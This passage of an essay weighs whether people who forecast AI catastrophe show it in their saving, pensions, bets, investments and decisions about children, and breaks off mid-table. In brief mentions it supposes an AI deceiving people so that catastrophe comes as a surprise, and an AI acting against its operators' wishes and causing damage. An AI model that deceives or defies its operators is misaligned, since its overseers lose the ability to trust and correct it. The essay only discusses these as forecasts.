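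Mowshowitz, who thinks an AI more capable than people would very likely be fatal if someone built it soon, advises his readers to save most of what they normally would, partly for psychological reasons. He thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but then feels empty, and that people who aren't ready for a normal future will be stressed by the thought of it. In the model's terms, he is arguing for a large γ, since extra spending now quickly stops being worth much. A person who gives catastrophe a 50% chance would aim for 71% of the usual standard of living in retirement if γ is 2, and 84% if γ is 4. The higher figure is close to his advice.

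He also advises against running up debts, except for a mortgage. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and intends to repay it has to start preparing now, so the loan gives them little extra to spend. The model's prediction that a person at 50% "would like to borrow" is therefore a weak test, and such a person might not find a lender anyway.

### Worlds where AI makes people rich or takes their jobs

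This section has so far considered only two futures, ordinary life and extinction, but many people who give catastrophe a high probability think a future of great abundance is at least as likely. *Rational retirement plans*, a post aimed at savers in their twenties to forties, assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive within twenty years. It concludes that money put away for twenty years or more will bring almost no benefit, because the savings will be wasted if superintelligence goes badly, and if it goes well, technology will make life so good and so cheap that a dollar will hardly matter.

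*Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* leans towards saving. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Its writer would probably rather save 1,000 dollars than spend it now if it could turn into a million by 2040, when there may be much better things to buy. The writer admits that capital may be worth nothing by then, but finds saving an easy choice because few things on sale in 2026 would improve their life.

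These two writers would disagree less if they said how rich a person will be *without* savings. Suppose AI makes everyone's spending rise a hundredfold whether they saved or not. With γ = 2, an extra dollar would be worth one ten-thousandth of what it is worth today. Even if a saved dollar grew a thousandfold, it would do only a tenth as much good as a dollar spent now. But if AI takes a person's job and nobody shares the gains from AI with her, her savings may be all she has to live on, and each dollar will be worth far more to her than it is today.

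*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations (2025)* models an economy in which AI speeds up productivity growth and AI labour displaces human labour. Households know that this will happen but not when. They have less reason to save now if they expect to be rich later, but the prospect of losing their wages gives them a reason to acquire capital first.

Someone who expects an AI boom might also expect their investments to earn 10% a year instead of 4%. With a 50% risk of catastrophe per decade, the formula then gives spending growth of (10 − 1 − 6.9)/2, or about 1.0% a year. This is the same as for someone who puts the risk at 10% per decade and expects ordinary returns. So a person with a high p(doom) can consistently plan to live better later if they are also optimistic about returns in the worlds that survive.

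Fear of poverty motivates some people who expect rapid AI progress. In the other reply to Annapurna, a user called StanislavKrym argued that people who foresee a "permanent underclass", whose labour nobody needs any more, have a reason to stay out of it but no reason to save less. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview about the beliefs of AI researchers, lists the wish to escape such an underclass among their motives for building advanced AI. A researcher who assigns a 20% chance to extinction and another 20% to mass unemployment might reasonably save more than a neighbour who expects neither.

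### Matching, penalties and early withdrawal

People who want to save may still not want to use a retirement account, because the law can make it expensive or impossible to withdraw the money for decades. In the summer of 2022, an AI alignment researcher at a party in London said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The person who later described this conversation on the Effective Altruism Forum had also begun to wonder about paying less into a pension.

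Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, answered in the comments and then expanded his answer into *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines (2024)*. He sometimes talks to people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect the future to make them rich or kill them. He thinks this is often a mistake in the United States because even unusually hopeful or gloomy people have a large enough chance of needing the money in old age to plan for it. He also says the money is easier to access than people think and has better legal protection than other savings.

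Kaufman's main example is the Roth 401(k). A 401(k) is an American retirement account that a worker holds through an employer, and in the Roth version the worker pays income tax before contributing but none on the growth. Kaufman points out that savers can often take back what they paid in before they are fifty-nine and a half, without tax or penalty, by first moving the account into another type, a Roth IRA. People usually hear that they will pay a penalty for withdrawing money this early. Five years after opening the account, savers may also be able to take out the growth in regular instalments or in cases of hardship. Creditors can't reach the first 1.5 million dollars or so if the saver goes bankrupt, and means tests generally ignore the account.

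The case for contributing is strongest when the employer adds money. Suppose a worker puts 1,000 dollars of her pay into a traditional 401(k), where she pays income tax on withdrawal instead of at the start. Her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar. She then changes her mind and takes everything out, paying tax at 22% and the 10% penalty. (The figures are invented, except for the penalty.)

| | Takes it as pay | Contributes, then withdraws early |
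|---|---|---|
| Her own money | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Employer's match | $0 | $500 |
| Income tax at 22% | −$220 | −$330 |
| Penalty at 10% | $0 | −$150 |
| Left to spend | $780 | $1,020 |

She ends up with 31% more than if she had never contributed. Even someone certain that the world will end in three years should therefore pay into this account, as long as the employer's share already belongs to her and the plan lets her withdraw in time. Many plans don't allow withdrawals until the worker leaves the company. But when she can withdraw in time, a critic can't infer anything about whether she believes her prediction of catastrophe from her paying in enough to get the match.

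Without the match, she would be left with 680 dollars. Mowshowitz argues that it doesn't take many years for the tax advantages to outweigh the penalty. If her investments earn 7% a year and she would otherwise pay 22% tax on those earnings every year, it takes about nine and a half years. That is soon enough for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% per decade, but probably too late for someone who thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. A Roth account would avoid most of the problem.

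It is harder to withdraw money early from a British pension than from Kaufman's American accounts. Savers generally can't withdraw anything before the age of 55. Employers have to contribute to most workers' pensions, so a worker who pays in only the minimum, as the researcher said his colleagues did, gets the employer's contribution while locking away as little as possible. People who take the risk seriously and have worked out their finances would probably do roughly the same. But many young people also pay in the minimum because they never change the default, and the story is one man's account of his colleagues' motives.

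### What people do with their savings

Nate Soares is the clearest example of someone who has stopped saving. He gives better than even odds that humanity doesn't have a decade left, and at that level the model predicts that a person of working age will save little or nothing. His statement "I do not save for retirement right now" fits that estimate. It is stronger evidence than the detail that made the headlines, that he has not added to his 401(k) for about ten years. Gioino reports that Soares opened the account at Google and left the company in 2014. Workers can't keep contributing to a former employer's 401(k), so his contributions would have stopped even if he had been saving elsewhere. He still has the account. Someone who planned to spend as much as possible now might have emptied it, but income tax and the early-withdrawal penalty would take a large part of the money.

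Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was not paying into a 401(k) in 2023 either. He told Marketplace in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he saw a substantial probability of catastrophe over a longer period and would want his money to be "more liquid" so that he was ready for an armed conflict or other disaster involving AI. He was keeping his money accessible because he might live through a disaster, rather than forgoing a retirement account because he expected to be dead. Kaufman's advice about early withdrawal is aimed at people like him.

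The same report describes Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI at the University of Virginia, and his wife Sharon. The couple were spending more than they used to, including on a very expensive extra holiday, and had not opened a college fund for their children, who were eight and six. They expected AI to become smarter than most people, which would make college pointless. These large changes to their finances came from a belief about education and work, so nobody could work out their p(doom) from them.

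Others are spending their savings. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026) ("They've stopped paying into social security and plan to spend all their savings") reprints in Chinese a Business Insider feature by Rob Price about people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to change everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, says he has less money each year than the year before, as the model predicts for someone who expects a high hazard. Another person finds it hard to imagine the money sitting in an account until the age of sixty, when the world will be so different. That person may fear dying or may only feel that plans have become useless.

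Some people take a middle course, still saving but spending more freely. Within a few months, one forum user came to expect very powerful AI about twenty years sooner. The user sought counselling, found that antidepressants helped, and kept saving for retirement while spending more on quality of life and giving more parties. A thirty-four-year-old who thought that AI would either destroy humanity or transform society still planned to save, but less than they had a few years earlier. Their behaviour is roughly consistent with the formula for a moderate hazard, and probably wouldn't look unusual on a bank statement.

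Kaufman recommends retirement accounts and saves for his own retirement. Yet *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* recounts that he and his wife, who had been giving away half of their income since 2014, drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025 because they thought little time was left for money to help keep very powerful AI from being disastrous. This spending is much better evidence of what they anticipate than whether Kaufman has a pension, because its timing and purpose match their stated belief.

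All of these people either chose to speak publicly or caught a reporter's attention, and people who have done something dramatic are more likely to do either. A survey could correct for this, but none seems to have asked people about both their p(doom) and their savings. The closest is the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026), which used a national panel of about 1,300 US household heads and asked about job loss rather than extinction. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%. After adjusting for other differences between workers, those who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller part.

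Standard economics predicts the opposite, that people who fear for their wages will save more while they still earn them. The most likely explanation is that many of the worried workers were already short of money. In the 2025 survey, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those whose purchasing power had held up. The survey recorded plans rather than actual saving, and it treated saving as separate from investing, so a worker who moved money into shares might have counted as saving less. A critic who found that people worried about AI were saving less could easily conclude that they expected catastrophe when they were in fact short of money.

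Even a person with plenty of money may stop saving because they expect AI to go extremely well. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Musk's advice on a podcast in January: "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." He expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone will be able to have whatever they want, and how well people live will no longer depend on wages or savings.

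Few people seem ready to follow Musk. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* summarizes a poll of Business Insider newsletter readers, in which only 6% of about 200 respondents said they would let AI take care of their future. Readers chose whether to reply, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) writes that she is optimistic about AI and owns shares through an index fund, but doesn't believe AI can suspend the basic laws of economics. She shows that a person can expect AI to make the country richer and still save.

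What people do with the money can sometimes show whether they expect disaster or plenty. StanislavKrym pointed out that rushing through a list of things to do before superintelligence arrives makes sense only if superintelligence will take those opportunities away. Someone who expects plenty could do most of them later, more cheaply. Other unusual choices fit either expectation. The Chinese writer who introduces Price's feature has heard of young AI researchers taking up smoking because they think AI will cure cancer within a few years, but a person who expected to die before a tumour could grow might also take it up.

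Price also interviewed an AI safety researcher, under the name Henry, who puts the chance that AI threatens everyone's survival within the next few years at about 50%. He is building a shelter against an engineered pandemic, with a pressurized tent, air filters and three years' worth of food, and expects it to cost less than $10,000. Nobody would need such a shelter in a world of plenty, and very few people would build one unless they feared a catastrophe, so it is stronger evidence of what he anticipates than an empty pension would be. The shelter also shows that he thinks a catastrophe might leave survivors, so a critic who assumed he was certain of extinction would misread it.

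## Betting on the end of the world

Critics usually learn about someone's pension or shelter only if that person mentions it. A bet is easier to check because both sides agree on the terms beforehand and can publish them. Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, both economists at George Mason University, have therefore challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to back their prediction with money. Cowen asks about their investments, while Caplan offers to bet against them.

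Cowen asks whether people who predict AI catastrophe are *short the market*, meaning that they have arranged to profit if share prices fall. Many reply that nobody can short the apocalypse. Cowen answers in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that an investor can profit from signs of deterioration that appear before the catastrophe. They could short some markets or "go long volatility" (buy something that gains value when prices swing widely), and spend the profits on relieving suffering in Somalia while there was still time.

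Cowen made the suggestion more concrete in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), which recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are well *out of the money*. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only after a crash. People who worry about AI can keep the rest of their money in ordinary shares and treat the puts as insurance. Few of them buy such puts, and Cowen suspects that "deep down" they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all". He is accusing them of saying they believe in a catastrophe that they don't expect.

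Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers thinks that shorting the market would be a terrible idea if AI boosts the economy and pointless if it kills everyone. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people who worry about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay off if share prices rise very fast. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of the AI safety worriers' view is that AI is a bubble.

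Cowen doesn't accept Nvidia shares as proof of belief, because shares can earn a normal return even if their owner's theory is wrong. He is right that they show little, since many people who have never worried about AI own them. But someone who expects a boom and then possibly the end of the world has no obvious reason to take a short position, so not having one is also weak evidence of disbelief.

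### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

An ordinary bet on extinction can't work. Suppose a sceptic offers to bet $1,000 against Eliezer Yudkowsky's $1 that humanity will still exist in 2030. Yudkowsky loses a dollar if humanity survives, but if it doesn't, nobody will be left to pay him and he couldn't spend the money. He should refuse at any odds, even if he is 99% sure of being right.

Caplan (2017) argues in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the solution is for the optimist to pay first. He announced that he had just sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless uncontrolled AI ends the world before 2030.

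Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, which Yudkowsky wrote and which are unfavorable to him. He loses if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, so he would have to pay even after a catastrophe that killed most people, the event to which Paul Christiano gave a 20% probability. Caplan's heirs can collect if anything unfortunate happens to him. Yudkowsky would also lose if someone deliberately ended the world with an AI under their control, though no heirs would then be alive to collect.

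The bet looks like a test of p(doom). Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and pays $200 with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability he assigns to doom. If a dollar is worth the same to him in 2017 and in 2030, he should accept only if p is above 50%.

But Yudkowsky could also have got an extra $100 in 2017 by drawing on savings or borrowing. Like the bet, either would have cost him something only if the world survived. Over thirteen years, $100 grows to $200 at about 5.5% annual interest after inflation. The table compares Caplan's offer with two alternatives at invented rates.

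| Where the $100 comes from | Cost in 2030 if humanity survives | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Savings that would have earned 4% | $167 | nothing |
| Caplan, at about 5.5% | $200 | nothing |
| A credit card at 15% | $615 | nothing |

Let v be the value to Yudkowsky of a dollar in 2030 if he is alive. The expected cost of the bet is then (1 − p) × 200 × v, and the expected cost of using his savings is (1 − p) × 167 × v. Both contain the factor (1 − p) × v, so the savings are cheaper whether he puts the risk at 1% or 99%. If his only alternative were the credit card, the bet would be cheaper, again whatever his estimate. A high p(doom) gives him more reason to want $100 now, but he should still get it from the cheapest source.

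The estimate does matter for someone who has no savings and can't borrow, but their other circumstances matter too. Suppose their impatience is 1% a year and they expect their spending to grow by 1.5% a year. With γ = 2, as in the savings examples, a dollar in 2030 is worth about 59 cents to them if they survive. They should take Caplan's offer if they put the risk above 16%, rather than 50%.

The same reasoning applies to Caplan. Extinction would make his other investments worthless too, so the bet suits him as long as they would earn less than 5.5% if the world survives. He himself calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, and he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. The bet is therefore poor evidence of either Caplan's confidence or Yudkowsky's fear.

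Yudkowsky also seems to have wanted to make a point. His terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save it. With only $100 at stake, making that point could easily have mattered more to Yudkowsky than the interest.

Caplan remarks that, despite Yudkowsky's legions of disciples, nobody else tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn did. This doesn't show that the disciples are insincere, because anyone with savings has a good reason to turn down a loan at 5.5%. A choice between a few dollars today and hundreds next month would reveal more, because interest rates can't explain why someone would take the smaller sum. Economists once made offers like this to followers of a doomsday preacher.

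### When money is worth nothing in one outcome

Bets on extinction are an extreme case of the general difficulty of working out people's beliefs from their choices. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer. The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to him in January 1971 with a counterexample. A man's beloved wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can choose between winning $100 if she lives and winning $100 if a coin lands heads. Without her he would enjoy nothing, so betting on the coin gives him only a one-in-four chance of winning money he can enjoy, and he bets on his wife. Savage's method implies that he thinks she is more likely to live than the coin is to land heads, but he thinks the two are equally likely.

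Savage replied that one could still imagine the money separately from the event. He was willing to suppose that the wife died medically and yet returned to her husband in good health. Economists now call preferences like the husband's *state-dependent utility*, because the value of money depends on what else happens.

Suppose a small bet pays a dollars if an event E happens and costs b dollars if it doesn't. A person should accept if

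p × v(E) × a > (1 − p) × v(not E) × b

where v is the value of an extra dollar in each case. Their choices reveal p and v only in combination. For example, a person who gives E a 20% chance, and would find a dollar four times as useful if it happened, accepts the same small bets as a person who gives it 50% and would find a dollar equally useful either way. If E is extinction, v(E) is zero and so is the left-hand side. People with every possible p(doom) short of certainty will then refuse the bet, and nobody can tell them apart. Savage's remedy doesn't help, since it is hard to imagine spending $100 after everyone has died.

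### Catastrophes that leave time to trade

Cowen's puts avoid this difficulty if share prices crash while people can still spend the money. He argues that in many of the bad scenarios, investors could cash in well before everyone dies. A war over AI, or an epidemic that left survivors, might give them time.

Whether the puts are worth buying depends on the person's annual hazard. Suppose, using invented figures, that $5,000 of puts would pay $100,000 if the market crashed within a year, and the chance of an ordinary crash is 3%. The puts are then worth $3,000 on average, and the seller charges the other $2,000 for taking the risk. Someone with a hazard like Evan Hubinger's would put the chance of a crash about one percentage point higher. The puts would be worth only about $4,000 to them, even if every AI catastrophe left investors time to collect. Someone with a hazard of 6.9% who thinks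 half of all AI catastrophes would leave enough time should value the puts at about $6,450.

Cowen's challenge is therefore stronger against people who think catastrophe is as likely as Nate Soares does than against those who put the probability near 10%. But insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money on average, because money may be unusually useful in a crash. Someone who would spend the $100,000 on trying to stop the catastrophe has a better reason to buy puts than someone who would spend it on themselves.

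At a conference debate in Berkeley, many people told Cowen that the end would be a complete surprise because the AI would be good at deception. He replied that they were predicting no event or argument would persuade any more investors before then, and he took this as a sign of a weak argument. But investors can accept the argument without selling their shares. Chivers, for example, takes the risk seriously and still expects a boom. Holding cash instead of shares would not help an investor if extinction came suddenly, so fear of it could spread widely without lowering share prices.

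Some people who fear AI have a reason to buy shares in AI companies such as Nvidia. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote from an outline by an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models households that fear losing their income to AI. In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but lowers the typical household's by a quarter. Companies that make AI do well in this event, so households buy their shares as insurance. With a 1% chance of such a leap each year, AI shares cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares. The gap shrinks as the risk of extinction rises, because nobody could collect on the insurance if humanity died out.

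### What interest rates can show

One person's trades are hard to interpret, but savers as a group influence interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 that real interest rates would be high if savers expected AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse. People save less if they expect either riches or death, so borrowers have to offer higher interest.

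This follows from the life-cycle model. A single saver takes the interest rate as given and changes their spending plans, but if everyone changes their plans at once, the rate has to move. Solving the formula for the rate gives

r = ρ + h + γ × g

where g is now the growth of spending in the whole economy. Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), works through an example with ρ = 1% and γ = 1. If spending grows by 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2%. If it grows by 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, the rate is 31%. An annual hazard of 6.9% would add 6.9 percentage points, while Hubinger's would add only about one.

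The paper checks the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates fairly directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. The paper also uses professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, and again finds higher real rates where forecasters expected more growth, but there is no comparable record for checking the link between real rates and extinction.

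The forum post concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that AI would transform the world within ten years, unless investors had mispriced the bonds. Halperin still held a similar view in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026). The thirty-year real rate was then 2.75%, which was half the rate in Caplan's bet. It was the highest in at least twenty years but within historical norms.

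The prediction about abundance has exceptions, some of which the paper lists. Rates need not rise if AI keeps inventing new things that people want to buy, or if people care only about how they compare with others. Rates may fall if AI makes future incomes less certain, because people would then save more as a precaution. The first two exceptions don't apply to extinction, because people can't spend their savings after they die, whatever AI has invented.

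Inequality could also keep rates low. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe investments falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, and the people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses investment in AI to estimate long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk, but the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. If either model is roughly right, investors could expect AI to transform the economy without bond yields rising much.

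In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how investors responded around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases when users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI closer.

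The simple model predicts the opposite if such releases make people expect more growth or more danger. The model fits the data if each release lowered the expected growth rate by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless plenty, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drops in that chance would add up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start by putting it at nearly three times Hubinger's figure, unless they became more worried between releases. This is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations.

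They also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so the risk of extinction cancels out of the ratio of their prices, just as p does in Caplan's bet. The ratio still moved for long-term bonds, so changing fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another reading, that good news about AI makes government debt safer because growth would improve the government's finances. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors may well take AI seriously, but nobody can yet infer from bond yields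 how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

Even a clear answer would reveal little about one person's sincerity, because interest rates roughly reflect an average of savers' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose people who see an annual hazard of 6.9% own 1% of all wealth and everyone else sees no risk. The average hazard is then 0.07%, which would raise rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Low rates may be a reason to think the pessimists are wrong, but not that they are pretending. Pessimists also can't easily profit from rates they think are too low, because a bet on a rise pays off only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money.

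### Bets on events along the way

A better test is to bet on something that a pessimist expects to see before any catastrophe, while money is still useful. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan describes one of his AI bets that can pay out in an ordinary world. He made it with Matthew Barnett, who researches trends in AI, after ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's last labour economics midterm. The bet is on how well an AI will do on six of Caplan's exams by January 2029.

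Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a longer bet. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if the economy passes one of several agreed thresholds by the end of 2044. Even these odds don't translate directly into probabilities, because $5,000 would be worth much less to him after an enormous boom than after a collapse.

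Yudkowsky also made a formal bet in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki, giving a chance of more than 16% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The wiki marks his prediction as correct. Christiano had given less than 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one. The bet is evidence that he expected rapid progress, but someone who thought AI would be wonderful could have made the same prediction.

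A bet that tests fear of AI needs an event that pessimists think is more likely than critics do. For example, a pessimist and a critic could bet on whether an AI system acting against its operators' wishes will cause at least a billion dollars of damage by the end of 2028. Suppose the pessimist gives this a 30% chance and the critic gives it 5%. The pessimist pays the critic $15 now and receives $100 if it happens. By their own estimates, the pessimist gains $15 on average and the critic gains $10. A dollar would be worth about the same to both of them after such an accident as without one, so the pessimist's probability still affects whether the bet is worth taking.

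Refusing one such bet shows little, because many people dislike gambling or can't be bothered to negotiate the terms. It means more when someone turns down a whole series of bets and can't propose one. That person may sincerely expect the end to come without warning but, like the owner of the floating dragon, has given critics little to check.

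## Having children

Critics could also ask why anyone who expects AI to kill everyone would have a baby. A child born now would turn ten at about the time the periods covered by Evan Hubinger's and Nate Soares's forecasts end. But inferring disbelief from a birth assumes that a believer would choose not to have children, and people with high estimates of the risk disagree about that. A higher risk of extinction gives almost everyone a reason to save less, but whether it also gives them a reason not to have children depends on what they think of short lives and how else they would spend the time.

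### Whether a short life is worth starting

Julia Wise and her husband, Jeff Kaufman, gave away 81% of their income in 2025 because of AI. In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Wise describes a "twilight world" that may be about to get much darker or much brighter, and asks whether it is fair to bring children into it. In the 1980s, a friend's parents asked their priest a similar question because of the risk of nuclear war, and he said yes. Wise thinks a reasonably happy person is better off with a short life than with none. Most children seem to her to be having a good time by about age one, so she thinks even 5 or 10 more years would be well worth it for them. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

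Wise admits there is little good data on children's happiness, and one of her readers disputes the research she cites on how happiness changes with age. Almost any contented child would give the same answer as hers. Wise already had her children when she wrote the essay, and she states no p(doom), so it shows how a worried parent can defend having children but not what Wise expected when she decided to have them.

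The opposing case starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to have the child, but the happiness the child would enjoy is no reason to have one. The reasoning is that nobody misses out on happiness by never existing. On a strict version of this view, ten good years cannot make up for even a small risk of a terrible death.

The LessWrong discussion *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* began with a different worry, that the joy of childhood depends on hope for the future and would be false without it. A parent of a toddler replied that their own childhood joy had come from books and games, and that they hadn't thought about the future at all. This is convincing about toddlers but less so about older children, since one of Wise's children used to check the window for asteroids after learning about the dinosaurs.

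Some people would advise against having children whatever the risk from AI. In another LessWrong discussion, *Would you have a baby in 2024*, one person calls ordinary human existence "not a kind of existence in which one should create a life". This person now expects superintelligence within five years, but had already urged people in 2012 to hold off on having children. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the person's childlessness to fear of AI.

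### How the child might die

Parents who accept Wise's view of short lives still have to consider how a short life might end. One commenter in the first LessWrong discussion argues that in most scenarios where AI kills everyone, it does so quickly. Wise assumes the worst case is death, rather than a dystopia or torture. She says she hasn't thought those alternatives through, and advises anyone undecided to think about them more than she has.

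Suppose a child is born at the start of a decade in which the yearly risk of AI catastrophe is constant, the risk then disappears, and a child who survives the decade lives to eighty. If the risk over the decade is 50%, the child can expect about 42 years of life: 7 before the age of ten, and half of the seventy years after that. Since the catastrophe has only a 50% chance of happening, the suffering in it would have to outweigh about 84 good years to make the child's prospects bad overall. If the risk is 10%, it would have to outweigh about 725. So a parent who expects a quick death could have a child at either probability, while one who fears long torture, or who gives happy years no weight, might refuse even at 10%.

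### What the parents want

Someone could think that a short life is good for the child and still not want to be the parent. The person who started the first discussion asked how they could look at their children and "not already be mourning their death from day 1". A commenter in the second wrote that people who expect their child to die with them will live with much more anguish than people who fear only for themselves. This anguish is a strong reason to stay childless for someone who anticipates the catastrophe, but it hardly applies to someone who only professes to anticipate it. A father answered that although his daughter will die one day, he doesn't mourn her in advance, because there is so much else about her to pay attention to.

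Parents may also see a baby's early years as exhausting work that is rewarded later. One mother had assumed that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first baby was born, she suddenly felt it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She wrote this while expecting her second. Her change of mind is a good reason for other people to distrust their forecasts of how they will feel, though a parent who regretted having a baby might be less willing to say so.

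The most direct challenge to the critics comes from someone who had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. This person, who counted themselves among "approximately the doomiest of doom-forecasters", was having a child that year. A critic would take the birth as a sign that the parent doesn't believe in doom, but the parent presented it as acting on their belief that a child's life is worth living even if it is short.

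The same person accepts one argument for not having a child yet, which is that someone who sees a high chance of disaster within two years shouldn't spend those years pregnant or looking after an infant. If pregnancy and the hardest period of parenthood take four years, the chance of getting through them without disaster is 96% at Hubinger's 10% risk per decade, 76% at 50% per decade, and 16% for Paul Bloom's professor, who gave 99%. So the argument isn't strong enough to settle the matter for most people with high estimates.

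Scott Alexander doesn't seem to have based his decision to have children on a calculation. *In The Long Run, We're All Dad* (2023) describes his visit to a fertility clinic in February 2023, after he and his wife had trouble conceiving. He lists several things that might go wrong, including his own infertility, his wife's, and the world ending in 2027 before an amazing child got a chance to change anything. Their twins were born that December. He jokes that he can't quite remember why he thought this was a good idea, and offers the excuse that he was enthusiastic about humanity's effort to understand and improve the world. The list shows that he was aware of the danger, but it is weak evidence of how strongly he anticipated it.

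### Time taken from work on the risk

People who think their work can make AI safer may also hesitate to have children because children take up time. Wise separates this concern from whether having a child would be fair to the child. She considers it legitimate to put the work first, and equally legitimate to make a personal decision that leaves less focus for work. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, particularly in the case of mothers. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field came to see childlessness as a sign of dedication. If that happened, a decision not to have children could reflect a wish for status as easily as a fear of AI.

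One person in the first discussion gives this consideration as part of the reason for not having a second child. They raised their estimate of the chance that very powerful AI would arrive by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%, and now expect it even sooner. They say the decision depends a lot on whether a person is working to reduce the risk and whether a child would interfere with that work, and they think a second child would interfere with theirs. Someone with the same forecast who works in a shop could have a second child without contradicting that forecast.

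Parenthood may also change how people work. Smith (2025), in *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now*, reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said becoming a father "totally rewired" his priorities. He also said people had told him they were glad about it because they thought a child would help him make better decisions for humanity. His account would be easier to assess if he had named a decision he made differently.

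### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

Short timelines can be a reason to have a child sooner. Another participant in the first discussion advises people who are going to have children to start early, partly because rapid changes in AI may demand a lot of attention later, when the children would be older and need less of it. People who expect the next few years to be the last normal ones might also want a child soon so that they don't miss parenthood.

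A person who expects the danger from AI to be over soon, whether it ends well or badly, has an obvious reason to wait before having children. If AI turns out well, they can have a child in a safer world, perhaps with medicine that extends fertility. If it turns out badly, they will have avoided watching their child die. The risk of waiting depends mostly on age. Someone of thirty can wait five years and probably still have a child, while a woman of thirty-nine may lose her only chance. Freezing eggs reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

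People also cite the future of work as a reason to wait. Yudkowsky once asked when the last person who would grow up to be employable in intellectual work was born, and suggested 2016 or 2020. One reply was that parents who would love a child with an intellectual disability are already prepared for a child whom AI outperforms. That reply doesn't address income, and a couple with little money could reasonably wait to see whether anyone will pay them or their child for work.

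### A comparison with 1800

A commenter in the first discussion asked whether people would not have had children when smallpox and other diseases killed so many of them. Alexander states that about 50% of babies in 1800 died before they were five, so on average only one of his twins would have survived. Gapminder, which compiles historical statistics, puts the worldwide figure at about 43%.

The table compares Alexander's figure with the prospects of a child born now in a rich country, where fewer than 1% of children die of ordinary causes before age ten. It assumes an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

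| Child | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Born now, no risk from AI | 99% to age ten |
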